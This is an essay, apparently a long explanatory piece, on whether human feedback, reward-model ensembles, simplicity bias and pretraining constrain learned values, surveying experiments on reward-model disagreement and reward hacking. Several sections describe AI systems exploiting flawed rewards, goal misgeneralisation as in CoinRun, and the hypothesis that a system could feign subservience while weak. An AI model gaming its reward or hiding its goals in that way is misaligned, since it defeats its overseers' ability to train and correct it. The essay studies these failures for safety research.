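The theorem covers only behaviour, so evidence from the brain could still separate values from mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game between Alice and Bob. Alice has a hand that loses only if Bob holds two particular cards, but Bob has been playing very confidently. She calls instead of folding. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce Bob by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he will. The two rewards are exact opposites but lead to the same action.

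If we could read the procedure in her head, we could check whether she estimates her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, and whether she calls when she thinks her chances are high or when she thinks they are low. That would tell us what she wants, provided we knew which quantity there was her estimated chance of winning. Neurons don't come with helpful names, as a program's variables may, so someone has to decide which activity counts as a belief and which as a desire. This may be feasible if the brain keeps beliefs and desires fairly separate.

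People do something similar every day without brain scans, and they often agree on who made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to human observers too, so they infer that people must share normative assumptions not learned from observation. People could pass these assumptions on by pointing out which actions were mistakes, but they agree less in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study, participants disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people violate a standard axiom of rationality. Some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Judgments about the institution are probably more like these cases than like judging that a chess player blundered by losing a queen.

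### Errors that more ratings reinforce

Mistakes affect ratings too. Raters' random errors average out as ratings accumulate. Systematic errors skew ratings the same way each time, so a reward model learns them along with the raters' values.

Suppose a plain, correct answer is worth 2 points and a confident, wrong one is worth 1, but raters respond as if confidence added 2 points. They then treat the wrong answer as worth 3 points, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicts that 73 percent of them will choose it. The observed share will usually be between 64 and 82 percent after 100 comparisons, and between 72 and 74 percent after 10,000, so more comparisons increase the reward model's certainty in the wrong ranking.

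In the comfort example, where data was missing, more ratings of options with equal comfort and freedom left several value models possible, one of which might have been right. Here, more ratings lead to a single, wrong ranking of the two answers. The error also affects familiar options, where missing data does no harm.

In the discussion *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, two participants debate a claim by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky that systematic rater errors would be fatal in a powerful system. He argues that the best predictor of human ratings also predicts the errors, and so gives high scores to cases that make people err. One participant asks why a reward model that is slightly off in a predictable direction would be catastrophic. The other agrees that errors are tolerable if they are small everywhere, but thinks ratings are wildly wrong in some cases. As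 a mild, everyday example, queues might take up 95 percent of the time at a theme park but only 30 percent of the memory of it. The first participant suggests that a trillion varied examples of happiness might leave no important feature undetermined. That would help with missing data, but if people label the examples from memory, all trillion labels will give the queues too little weight.

Some developers try to discount ratings that are likely to be wrong. They multiply the difference in scores in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number β that represents how rational the rater is. When β is 0, the formula treats the choice as a coin toss and the reward model learns nothing from it. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) criticises methods that set β for a whole question, because they also discount the answers of raters who avoided the bias, and instead treats bias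 as a property of the particular response. A developer still needs a way to recognise a biased response, and the ratings don't provide one. Someone can check the confident, wrong answer against the facts, but there is no such record to check for a way of life that nobody has tried.

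## Do reward models that agree on familiar cases disagree on new ones?

The proofs so far show that many value models can fit the same human judgments, but not that ordinary training produces models that differ much. A neural network's inductive bias might lead it to roughly the same function every time. One way to find out is to train the same network on the same data several times and compare the resulting models on new cases.

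D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) took this approach to machine learning in general in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They retrained models with different random seeds, which determine the chance elements of training such as a network's starting weights, and tested them under conditions unlike the training data. They call a training procedure underspecified when it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data, which comes from the same source as the training data but is kept back for testing. Developers often treat such models as interchangeable, but the models can behave very differently in use.

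### Twenty-five reward models from one recipe

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, did the same with reward models. They pretrained five language models, called base models, on a large body of text, varying only the random seed, which set the starting weights and the sample of text. They then fine-tuned each base model on human comparisons five times with different seeds, which gave 25 reward models for each task. They did this at three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters.

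One task was to summarise Reddit posts. On held-out comparisons, the 25 reward models of each size were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. Eisenstein and colleagues then had a language model write 64 summaries of each post and, for each reward model, selected the summary it scored highest.

| Size of reward model | Accuracy on held-out comparisons | Same favourite out of 64, shared pretraining | Same favourite out of 64, separate pretraining |
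|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% | 59% | 30% |
| 770 million | 69.3% | 55% | 26% |
| 3 billion | 71.4% | 43% | 26% |

Two reward models with separate pretraining picked different summaries about three times in four, though they agreed far more often than the 1.6 percent expected if both chose at random.

Some of this disagreement is harmless, because the best few of 64 summaries may be about equally good. The scores better indicate how much the disagreement matters. At the largest size, an average summary scored 0.67, while the summaries a reward model rated highest averaged 2.88 on that model. Those same summaries scored 2.63 on other reward models built on the same base model, and 2.35 on reward models built on different base models. About three-quarters of the apparent improvement therefore remained when the summaries were scored by separately pretrained models.

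The highest of many noisy scores tends to overstate the winner's quality, so we should expect some gap between 2.88 and the other two figures. The gap between 2.63 and 2.35 is more informative because neither figure comes from the scores used to pick the winner. Reward models that share a base model also share some of its quirks, and fine-tuning the same base model again won't reveal them.

Two models that are each right 71 percent of the time can still disagree, because they can be wrong about different pairs. Separately pretrained models of the largest size disagreed 22 percent of the time even when choosing between only two summaries, so some of their differences existed before the larger search made them matter more.

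The variation also appears in a newer family of language models than the one *Helping or Herding?* used. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models, all fine-tuned from Google's 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the same comparisons. They gave the same answers different scores, and the scores differed by more than a constant added to every score, which would have been harmless.

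### Training against a single reward model

Picking the best of 64 summaries only selects among those the language model would have written anyway, whereas reinforcement learning changes what it writes. Engineers usually penalize the trained model for departing from the original, as measured by the KL divergence, which is large when the trained model often produces text that the original would rarely produce. A weight λ sets the strength of the penalty.

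Eisenstein and colleagues sampled summaries every 2,000 steps of such training and checked how similarly pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell during training, as the system learned to score well on the particular reward model that trained it. It fell furthest when the penalty was weak, and it was lower between reward models that had been pretrained separately.

They scored the trained systems with a larger reward model fitted to the same human data. In a second task, they trained systems to act as helpful assistants, using single reward models of the smallest size. Halving λ from 0.05 to 0.025 let these systems drift further, and their average score on the larger model fell from 1.03 to −0.35. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the same change raised the score from 2.02 to 2.32, and a further cut to 0.01 lowered it slightly to 2.25. The larger model's scores may have been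 too high, since it was trained on the same comparisons. Evaluation by a separate language model that was not trained on those comparisons showed more cases where further training made the answers worse.

A reward model can also have defects that the agent trained alongside it never encounters. In the method of Christiano and colleagues, the agent and the reward model learn together, and researchers usually judge the reward model by how well that agent performs. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, instead froze the finished reward model and used it to train a new agent from scratch. They generated the comparisons from a known reward function, so they could measure each agent's true performance.

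In one experiment with a simulated runner called HalfCheetah, the original agent practiced for 8 million steps instead of 1 million, with the same number of comparisons. The original agent performed better, but new agents trained with the resulting reward model performed worse. With more practice, the clips showed mostly good running. McKinney and colleagues suspect that the clips covered too little of the range between bad and good running for the reward model to guide a beginner.

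Their other main experiment shows the mechanism more clearly. An agent in two rooms joined by a doorway earns reward for staying in the inner one. The original agent mostly stayed there, so the comparisons barely constrained the scores in the outer room, and some places in it received high scores for no reason. These scores did the original agent little harm because it rarely went to the outer room. Some new agents did much better than the original, but almost as many earned close to nothing.

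Averaging five reward networks reduced the spurious scores, and every new agent then did at least as well as the original. McKinney and colleagues warn that what helps in such simple worlds may not help at a larger scale. For example, extra practice caused harm with the runner but did not clearly do so in their grid worlds.

### What averaging removes

An ensemble, which combines the scores of several reward models, helps when the models make different mistakes, because a bad answer that one model scores highly will usually get a low score from the others. In the summary task, the summary that a single 3-billion-parameter reward model scored highest beat an ordinary summary 85.3 percent of the time, according to the larger judge. An ensemble of five models with the same pretraining raised this to 87.3 percent, and five with separate pretraining raised it to 90 percent. Eisenstein and colleagues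 also tried taking the median score and subtracting points for disagreement, which made little difference.

Averaging the reward models in the ensemble didn't remove the mistakes they all made. In the human data for the assistant task, about 8 percent of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After training with the ensemble, about half of the model's answers were lists. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied more of the original text. In a third task, where the reward models scored summaries for faithfulness to their source, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

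Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give the arithmetic. Suppose there are J reward models, each with errors of variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The error of their average score then has variance

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

If the errors are unrelated, ρ is 0 and the variance falls to σ²/J. If ρ is positive, the variance never falls below ρσ², however many models there are. In Afrin and Shihab's tests with small models, a panel of four was about as useful as 1.5 independent models, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that level, even an unlimited number of models would be only as useful as 1.8 independent ones. The true correlation may be somewhat lower, because they measured errors against another model's scores, and noise in those scores looks like error shared by the whole panel.

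They also proved that no one can detect a shared error from the scores alone. Suppose five reward models all give a new option a score of 10. Its true value may be 10, or it may be 0, in which case all five are wrong by 10. The scores are the same either way, so detecting the error requires outside evidence of quality. A person can supply this evidence for a summary by reading it, but not for an option that no human can judge.

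Reward models can also agree merely because they were set up the same way. In the comfort example, a thousand runs of the learning program would all give the institution a score of 5 because they share a starting point and a unit of measurement, even though the raters' choices also fit a score of 0 or 20.

### How a small average error can hide a large one

Developers commonly test a reward model by its average accuracy on held-out data, but this average barely reflects errors on rare options. Suppose ordinary options are all worth 0 and the model scores them correctly. One rare option makes up 0.1 percent of the data and is worth −10, but the model scores it slightly above 0. This error of about 10 adds only 0.001 × 10 = 0.01 to the average error. But a system that always picks the highest-scoring option will pick this one every time and lose 10.

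*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (2025) calls this an error-regret mismatch. Regret is again the shortfall from the best behaviour, here measured as a share of the gap between the best and worst behaviour. The paper proves that a low enough average error guarantees low regret if every action in every situation has some chance of appearing in the data. In the example, an average error below 0.01 rules out an error of 10 on the rare option.

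The guarantee becomes hard to use when some options are very rare. If the bad option makes up one part in a million of the data, the average error has to be below 0.00001 to rule out an error of 10 on that option. The average error the guarantee allows is proportional to the probability of the rarest option, and the proof shows that this requirement can be relaxed by at most a factor of √2. If an option is absent from the data, even an average error of zero puts no limit on the error for that option.

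Developers usually have to accept some fixed level of error. A reward model with that much error can still lead to high regret whenever some bad course of action makes up a small enough share of the data. Collecting different data won't solve this if there are many ways to behave badly. Suppose the permitted error is 1 percent of the range of rewards, and 100 bad courses of action have no steps in common. Their shares of the data can't add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one has a share of 1 percent or less.

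The paper's example is a chatbot that should refuse to explain how to build a bomb. The chatbot could give the harmful answer in many styles, such as with a cat emoji in place of every space. Almost no training data looks like that, so a reward model could give such an answer a high score with almost no effect on its average error.

A KL penalty makes such an error harder to exploit, but the protection is limited. With the penalty, the best strategy multiplies each option's original probability by e^(score/λ), then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose λ, the penalty's weight, is 1 and all ordinary options score 0. A bad option with an original probability of 0.1 percent then needs a score of about 6.9 before the system picks it half the time. An option with a probability of one in a million needs about 13.8, only twice as much, although it is a thousand times rarer. If both options are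 really worth −10, these scores add about 0.017 and 0.00002 to the average error. So even with the penalty, an error large enough to make the system pick a bad option half the time is harder to detect in testing when that option is rarer.

The paper proves a general version for reinforcement learning from human feedback. If every prompt has some bad answer that the original model is unlikely enough to give, a reward model's low error on data from the original model cannot guarantee good behaviour after training. But if the data cover everything and the error is small enough, training with a penalty will leave the system better than the original model, unless the original is already the best choice once the penalty is counted.

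In these worst-case results, a data set is unsafe if any reward model with a low error would lead to bad behaviour, however unlikely training is to produce that model. A co-author who posts on the forum LessWrong as Lukas acknowledges that deep learning usually does better than the worst case, and leaves open how many real failures have this cause. The two-room experiment shows that ordinary training can produce spurious high scores where data are scarce. The Reddit summaries suggest that the damage is often moderate, since most of the gain remained when the judge changed.

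### Data that leave out bad behaviour

Bad options may be rare in the data because people avoid producing them. This is a particular problem in robotics, where failures are expensive and can be dangerous. Developers also often remove failed attempts from their data because they want robots to imitate successes. In *Position: Good Embodied Reward Models Need Bad Behavior Data*, Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) tested three recent reward models that score videos of robots. They compared the scores with those of people who had watched the same robots.

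The reward models ordered pairs of attempts as people did 72 to 77 percent of the time when a robot only had to pick up an object and put it somewhere, but only 52 to 62 percent of the time when it had to use a tool. Guessing would give 50 percent. In one video, a robot lifts a lid and knocks it against a bowl, despite instructions to avoid the bowl. All three reward models gave the attempt high scores, so comparing them would not have exposed the mistake.

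Tian and colleagues blame the lack of bad behaviour in the training data, but they didn't train the same reward model with and without examples of it. Instead, they added examples of failures to the prompt of one of the three reward models, which uses the general-purpose model GPT-5 to score videos. Written descriptions of failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8 percent on simple tasks. Adding scores for each moment of the failed attempts improved it by about 10 percent, even on tasks such as pouring and using tools.

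This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because tool use may be harder to judge for other reasons. Tian and colleagues consider the objection that models pretrained on the web have already seen plenty of accidents, and reply that such material rarely shows which robot actions people would penalise, or how heavily. They also doubt that a reward model could make up for the missing data by estimating its own uncertainty, because it is very hard to work out from successes alone how often the model would approve of a failure.

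### Whether larger models agree more

In *Helping or Herding?*, larger reward models were more accurate but hardly more consistent with each other. On summaries, separately pretrained models agreed slightly less often at 3 billion parameters than at 220 million. When scoring 32 answers on the assistant task, they ranked the same one highest 32 percent of the time at the smallest size and 35 percent at the largest. Reward models that shared a base model agreed less at larger sizes on both tasks.

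Larger models seem to withstand optimisation better. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites earlier work in which training against larger reward models produced better results by an independent standard. It also cites a finding that, among models trained directly on human preferences without a separate reward model, one with 6.9 billion parameters over-optimised less than one with 1 billion. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found less exploitation of flawed rewards when the system being trained was larger. But even at 32 billion parameters, with the better of two reward designs and clean data, the rate of exploitation was 11.9 percent. Fresh human feedback also helps, though according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), each further round of retraining brings a smaller gain.

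These results concern how well the trained systems perform, and two reward models could each train a good system and still disagree about unfamiliar options. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) comes closer to measuring disagreement, although it studies language models rather than reward models. In its experiments, models generated the preferences of 20 invented people among destinations. Versions of one model with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters gave the same most common destination only 30 percent of the time. Changing the model's size altered the results much more than rerunning the same model did. But people's tastes in destinations differ, so this doesn't show that either version was wrong.

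The evidence therefore doesn't show that larger reward models disagree less, and the only direct comparison here stops at 3 billion parameters. If larger models did converge, their agreement could be less informative. Afrin and Shihab cite studies that found correlated errors across large model families, and disagreement reveals less when models share more errors.

### How new the new cases were

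Most of these experiments tested mild changes. The Reddit summaries came from a language model trained to summarise Reddit posts, and the robots did household tasks that any adult could judge. None of this is as far from the training data as a way of life that no one has tried, so the finding that three-quarters of the gain in summaries held up may not apply to such an option. Where the data constrain them less, reward models might disagree much more, or they might all make the same mistake, as they did with lists.

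The two-room experiment is closest to the harder case, because the comparisons covered only one room, and the new agents could enter the other. But McKinney and colleagues had written the true reward for both rooms, so they knew which scores were wrong.

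## Does a preference for simple functions select the intended values?

When human judgments don't determine an option's score, the learner's inductive bias does. Neural networks are strongly biased towards functions that are simple in a sense researchers can measure. If the values we intend are also simple in that sense, networks might extrapolate correctly to options nobody has rated.

### Why networks generalise at all

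Suppose a function takes seven yes-or-no inputs and outputs yes or no. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs and 2^128 possible functions. After a learner sees the right answers for 64 combinations, 2^64 functions, or about 2 × 10^19, still fit. For any unseen combination, half of those functions output yes and half output no, so a learner that picks one at random does no better on the other 64 combinations than a coin toss. To do better, it has to favour some fitting functions over others for reasons that don't come from the data. No such preference is best for every purpose, since all learners do equally badly on unseen combinations when averaged over every possible target function.

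To measure which functions networks favour in this setting, Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis gave a small network random weights, recorded which function it computed, and repeated this up to ten billion times (*Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, 2018). If all functions were equally likely, almost certainly none would have come up twice. Instead, the frequencies matched a curve on which the most common function turns up about once in 89 draws and the rarest is about 39 orders of magnitude less likely. Ten billion draws can reveal only about ten of those orders of magnitude, so the rest are extrapolated from the curve. The common functions were all simple, meaning that a compression program could greatly shorten each one's list of 128 outputs.

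This agrees with a bound from information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

P(f) is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f, and K(f) approximates the length in bits of the shortest description of f. The constants a and b depend on the network but not on f. Each extra bit of description lowers the upper bound on P(f) by the same factor.

Networks favour simple functions and also generalise well, but this doesn't prove that one causes the other. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested the link using a type of network in which a wider spread of initial weights weakens the preference for simple functions. They trained networks with a strong and a weaker preference on 64 of the 128 combinations until the networks made no errors, starting from 1,000 random settings, and tested them on the other 64. The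 networks with the weaker preference did much worse when the target function was simple, and both kinds did poorly when it was very complex. Networks that classified handwritten digits and small photographs showed a similar pattern.

Mingard and colleagues estimate that even the weaker preference made the simplest functions about 10^25 times more likely than the average function. This wasn't enough because the number of functions with a K-bit description grows as 2^K. In the more strongly biased network, the probability of each function falls roughly as 2^(−K), which cancels that growth, so the network is about as likely to compute a function of one complexity as of another. The other network is more likely to compute a complex function than a simple one because there are so many more complex functions.

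### What simplicity can and cannot rule out

The cancellation allows a rough calculation. Suppose the intended function has a 20-bit description, which gives it a weight of 2^(−20). An unrelated function matches 64 yes-or-no answers by luck with probability 2^(−64). There are about 2^K functions at each level of complexity, each with weight 2^(−K), so the lucky matches at each level have a total weight of 2^(−64). Over 128 levels, this comes to 2^(−57). The intended function is then more than a hundred billion times as likely as all the lucky matches together. (The calculation ignores near-copies of the intended function that differ from it in a few cases.)

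In the comfort example, comfort and freedom always coincide in the data, so more ratings of the same kind can't distinguish the rival functions. Their relative odds depend only on the difference in their description lengths. If the intended function takes 10 more bits to describe than its rival, the rival is about 1,000 times as likely.

Mingard and colleagues drew the test cases from the same 128 combinations as the training cases, so their results explain success on held-out data better than success on a new kind of option. They also found that the function the strongly biased network learned most often was typically simpler than the target. A network that learned human values in the same way might leave out qualifications that weren't needed to fit the training data.

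### Different meanings of "simple"

A function can be simple in the sense that it has a short description, that random weights are likely to compute it, or that it is easy to learn early in training. These properties often occur together, but they can favour different values.

If the learner can refer to comfort and freedom directly, "comfort" is a shorter description than "half comfort plus half freedom", and so is "freedom". A learner that chooses the shortest description would score the all-providing institution at 10 or 0, and it would have no basis for choosing between them because the two descriptions are equally short. Now suppose the learner gives comfort and freedom one weight each, with the weights drawn at random from a bell curve centered on zero. Among the combinations that fit the data, half and half is the most likely because it has the smallest weights overall, so the institution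 scores 5.

Ease of learning depends on how the data represent each feature. When the clerk recorded comfort in units half the size, its weight grew twice as fast, and the institution's score rose to 8. Something similar may happen in larger networks, where a feature learned early can account for most of the data and leave little error for a slower feature to correct. Mingard and colleagues cite work from 2019 reporting that networks learn increasingly complex functions as training goes on. They also cite a comparison in which training found roughly the same functions as choosing weights at random and keeping only the settings that fit the data. But they think that much of large language models' recent progress probably comes from biases that the training process adds.

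Features that are easy to learn are sometimes the wrong ones. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that problems that took nature millions of years to solve are unlikely to have trivial solutions. If a simple system appears to solve one, even on held-out data, it is probably using a superficial feature that is reliable only in the training context. The paper proposes using a deliberately weak network to detect such shortcuts. Judging a way of life looks like such a problem, but distrusting the simplest function doesn't determine which of the many more complex ones to trust.

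### The case for expecting strange preferences

Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes the best-known argument that training won't produce the intended values, by comparing training to evolution. Human tastes evolved among foods in which sweetness and fat indicated energy, but this did not determine whether people would like foods that did not yet exist. People turned out to like ice cream and sucralose, a sweetener that provides almost no energy. An alien who had studied human evolution closely might have predicted a taste for something fatty, sweet and salty, but raw bear fat with honey and salt flakes fits that description at least as well as ice cream.

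Yudkowsky and Soares expect the link between an AI system's training and its eventual preferences to be just as twisted. In passages quoted in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (Hanson, 2025), they predict that companies will get systems that "want weird and surprising stuff", and that the surprise is very unlikely to be pleasant. They write that most powerful AI systems built by anything like current methods would not choose to fill the future with happy, free people, in the same way that most alien species would not choose to have a large prime number of stones in every home.

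This last step resembles what *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) calls a counting argument. If we draw from a space with many more Xs than Ys, and have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. For value models, the argument is that many functions fit people's judgments but few of them capture the intended values, so training will probably produce one that doesn't.

### Whether the number of functions matters

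Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show that the same reasoning would predict that neural networks never generalise. They are disputing the claim that training will probably produce systems that only pretend to share our goals, because so many goals would give a system a reason to pretend. In their example, a network learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs, and the number of functions that fit the 992 sums has about 430 million digits. Hardly any of these functions get even half of the remaining sums right. If they were all equally likely, the network would almost certainly fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do generalise.

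Belrose and Pope cite an experiment showing that networks can represent the bad functions. The researchers rewarded networks for failing on cases outside their training set, and got networks that were almost perfect on the training data and no better than chance elsewhere. These networks' weights were often close to those of networks that generalise well. Ordinary training avoided these solutions and reached 98.5 percent accuracy on the test data.

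Belrose and Pope conclude that functions shouldn't be treated as equally likely. A falling die can take a vast number of orientations but almost never comes to rest on a corner. Commenters on the essay mostly accepted this and replied that the counting argument needs weights. Simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters, so someone who counts settings instead of functions will correctly predict that networks generalise. One commenter maintained that, even after weighting, the generalisations he wouldn't want vastly outnumber those he would. Another asked why the same reasoning doesn't also rule out image classifiers, or assistants that follow instructions in languages absent from their instruction training.

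The weighted argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on which functions are simple, and neither commenter showed which ones are in the case of human values. The success of networks at addition doesn't show this either, because a network that has learned the wrong rule for addition will soon get a sum wrong, while a value model that has learned to track comfort instead of freedom makes no errors until it judges an option that provides one without the other.

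Belrose and Pope do address features that coincide. The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that natural selection could not favour frogs that aim at flies over frogs that aim at small black dots, since the dots in a frog's surroundings were usually flies. Belrose and Pope reply that a frog has no precise inner goal for selection to get right. Evolution only has to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet, and training only has to do the same for AI systems. This is a good answer for frogs in their usual surroundings, but it works less well for a system that searches for high-scoring options, because the search is likely to find options where the features no longer coincide.

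### How far the comparison with evolution goes

Pope also disputes the comparison with evolution directly. Evolution acts on the genome, which sets up a person's learning process, and each generation then learns its values afresh. Modern people therefore learn to like ice cream by eating it in a modern environment, finding it rewarding and coming to want more, rather than by meeting it as a new food after their training has ended. Pope concludes that developers should not reward AI systems for bad actions. He grants that this isn't easy, because developers often use learned reward functions without knowing exactly what those functions reward.

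In his objection, Pope distinguishes what a person comes to want from the inborn reactions that reward the person for eating. Those reactions are something like a value model. Evolution fitted them to ancestral foods, and they now score foods that no ancestor ate. Sucralose gets a high score because it is sweet, and sweetness used to accompany energy. So even if the comparison is a poor guide to how an AI system acquires its goals, it fairly illustrates how a reward model can go wrong on a new option.

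In a discussion of Hanson's essay, Falk Lieder argued that such errors can be predictable, as the taste for ice cream was. An animal with limited brainpower needs detectors for useful things such as energy-rich food. Those detectors will check only a few features, and only as precisely as the ancestral environment required, so something new that shares those features will set them off. Lieder thought developers could predict many failures of AI systems in the same way and then prevent them or restrict how the systems are used. Erich Grunewald replied that this works for ice cream and contraception but not for poetry, chess or monasticism, which are also widespread and seem much further from anything evolution selected for. We may be able to use the method to predict that a value model will misjudge some new options, but not which ones.

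Hanson objects that the argument from evolution applies to any descendants changed by selection or training, including human ones, so it would imply that they too will lack joy and kill anyone weaker than themselves. Some people he spoke to answered that AI systems will change faster than people do, or that human desires are less pliable. He replies that human culture also changes quickly and makes people quite pliable. His objection counts against the claim that a mind's history gives no evidence about what it will want later. It doesn't show that a particular value model will extrapolate well, and someone could accept the parallel and worry about both kinds of descendant.

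Animal breeding may be a better comparison than natural selection, because breeders choose what they select for. The philosopher Maarten Boudry, quoted in the same discussion, points out that breeders have ruthlessly selected dogs against aggression and that most dogs are friendly. Companies likewise retrain chatbots that behave badly. Christiano also prefers this comparison. He thinks people bred for friendliness would probably stay friendly across the range of current human behaviour, but that their friendliness could plausibly disappear if their abilities far exceeded those of current humans.

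Defenders of the pessimistic view reply that selection controls only the traits it acts on. A tiger is bright orange because its prey can't easily tell orange from green, so the colour doesn't make hunting harder. Breeders selected bulldogs for their faces and unintentionally gave them breathing problems. Breeders also start with an animal whose nature they know fairly well. The comparison supports some confidence in how value models will judge options similar to those people have judged, but much less in how they will treat features that never affected a judgment.

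### Can we learn the rules in time?

Much of this disagreement is about whether generalisation is regular enough for people to learn its rules from experience before a mistake becomes irreversible. If it is, developers can use harmless cases to find out which features networks tend to rely on, and choose training data accordingly. If small accidents of training determine which features a system relies on, developers can learn little about the next system from experience with one.

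There is evidence that the way networks generalize is predictable on average. Mingard and colleagues used a network's bias before training, and how well functions of each complexity fit the target, to predict how complex the learned functions would be. The predictions captured the main trends. Belrose and Pope also cite research in which performance on training data was an excellent predictor of performance on fairly different test data. But individual networks can still vary. Mingard and colleagues' networks learned many different functions from different starting weights, just as the 25 reward models trained with one recipe often selected different summaries.

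*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticises Yudkowsky and Soares for not presenting a theory that data could refute. A prediction about which of two coinciding features a network will learn would be testable. Timing is a harder issue, because Yudkowsky and Soares think a system might act subservient while weak and pursue its own version of subservience once it has power. Hanson doubts that all influence has to come early, since people might have a long time to observe varied behaviour and reward what they like. That would help with options people can try and reverse, but not with an option that removes their ability to object.

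### The coin at the end of the level

A well-known experiment from 2022 tested two coinciding goals in the video game CoinRun. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. As a commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay recounts, the agent learned to go right instead of learning to collect the coin. Both goals had earned the same reward in training. Going right was presumably the simpler one for the network, because it doesn't require recognising a coin. A preference for simplicity therefore seems to have selected the wrong goal. (The experiment trained an agent and not a value model, so it shows which goal described the agent's behaviour, not how the agent would have scored a level.)

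In further training runs, the researchers put the coin in random places in just a couple of percent of the episodes, and the agent learned to collect it. A vast number of odder rules would also have fitted this data, such as collecting the coin only in levels that looked like those episodes and going right everywhere else, but the network learned none of them. Once the data excluded the simplest unintended goal, the intended one seems to have been the next simplest.

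This result partly supports both sides. A coincidence in the data led to the wrong goal, as the pessimists would expect, but the remedy worked as if generalisation followed fairly simple rules. The remedy required someone to know which two features coincided and build levels that separated them. For a new way of life, people may not know which features coincide, and it is much harder to separate comfort from freedom in a real society than to move a coin in a game level.

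### Simple for which learner?

Whether "collect the coin" is simpler than "go right" depends on what the learner can already represent. For an agent that started with a reliable coin detector, the two goals might have been about equally easy to learn. Belrose and Pope argue more generally that if we measure a hypothesis by its length in a language that gives short codes to likely hypotheses, calling it simple only repeats that it is likely. An intuition that human values are simple, or complicated, is therefore weak evidence about what a network will learn.

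Suppose a learner has a ready-made feature for comfort but has to build one for freedom out of hundreds of observations about choices, threats and alternatives. Each extra bit needed to describe a function roughly halves its odds, so if comfort and freedom always coincide in the data, the learner will almost certainly settle on comfort. If it already has a feature for each, freedom no longer has that disadvantage, but nothing makes the learner favor freedom over comfort.

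A preference for simplicity thus selects the intended values only if they are the simplest function, in the learner's own terms, that fits people's judgments. The evidence here doesn't show that they are, but it suggests that people can sometimes make them so by adding cases that exclude the simpler rivals, as with the coin. Pretraining on human writing might also help by giving a network ready-made features for things people care about. But the same writing could give it an equally short description of what people tend to approve of, which would fit their ratings at least as well as a description of what is good for them.

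## Does pretraining on human text supply the missing constraint?

Before a base model becomes a reward model, it learns to predict a vast amount of human text. Representing what freedom is and why people want it helps the model predict an argument about curfews or a letter of resignation. Optimists infer that human feedback only has to indicate which of the model's existing concepts the raters care about, and that this concept will then extend to options nobody has rated. Forethought's *How important is the model spec if alignment fails?* lists this as one possibility for how AI systems acquire values. If a value is common in pretraining text, the model may need to learn only "a pointer" to a detailed part of its picture of the world.

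Pointing to a concept the model already has would take little data. If the model had a million candidate concepts and each answer from a rater ruled out half of those remaining, 20 answers would leave about one. But no answer can separate concepts that coincide in the data, as comfort and freedom did, so pretraining must also make the model favour the intended concept over the others that fit the data.

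Pretraining seems to supply the missing constraint for grammar. In one experiment, researchers gave RoBERTa, an early language model, training examples that fitted both a grammatical rule and a superficial shortcut. With enough pretraining, the model went from relying on the shortcut to favouring the rule.

### Would any capable learner find the same concepts?

According to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the world has a structure that leads most capable learners to the same concepts. "Tree" is a useful category for a carpenter, a bird-watcher and a text-predicting network because knowing that something is a tree lets each of them predict a lot about it. If human values consist of concepts like this, a network's concept of freedom, for example, should match ours even when applied to a way of life that no text describes.

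Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, tested OLMo3 and Apertus, two language models whose developers have released versions saved throughout pretraining. In one test, they fine-tuned a model on the distances between known cities and a city identified only by a new name, then asked it which city that was. To answer, the model has to connect the new name to a place it already represents.

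Another test has the same structure as the comfort example. The model receives obvious claims labelled true or false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. In these examples, the claims that sound true are the ones that are true. The model must then classify claims whose truth doesn't match how they sound, such as the true claim that a day on Mercury lasts longer than its year.

During pretraining, the models switched suddenly back and forth between judging by truth and judging by plausibility. Wen and colleagues found the same switching in problems where a few sums happened to have the answers 1, 2 and 3 and the next sum did not have the answer 4. The 32-billion-parameter OLMo3 solved 81 percent of these problems after 2.17 trillion tokens of training text (a token is a word or a piece of one), none after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7 percent after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary benchmarks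 stayed steady throughout.

Wen and colleagues suspect that general and shallow methods compete for a network's limited capacity, and that the most recent training text determines which the network uses. Larger models did better but still switched between the two on harder tasks. The point at which pretraining stopped also affected the results of later safety training. After the same safety training, a version from 4.5 trillion tokens, which Wen and colleagues chose because it did well on their tests, withstood 53 percent of attacks that supplied the start of a harmful answer, compared with 21 percent for a version from 4.9 trillion tokens.

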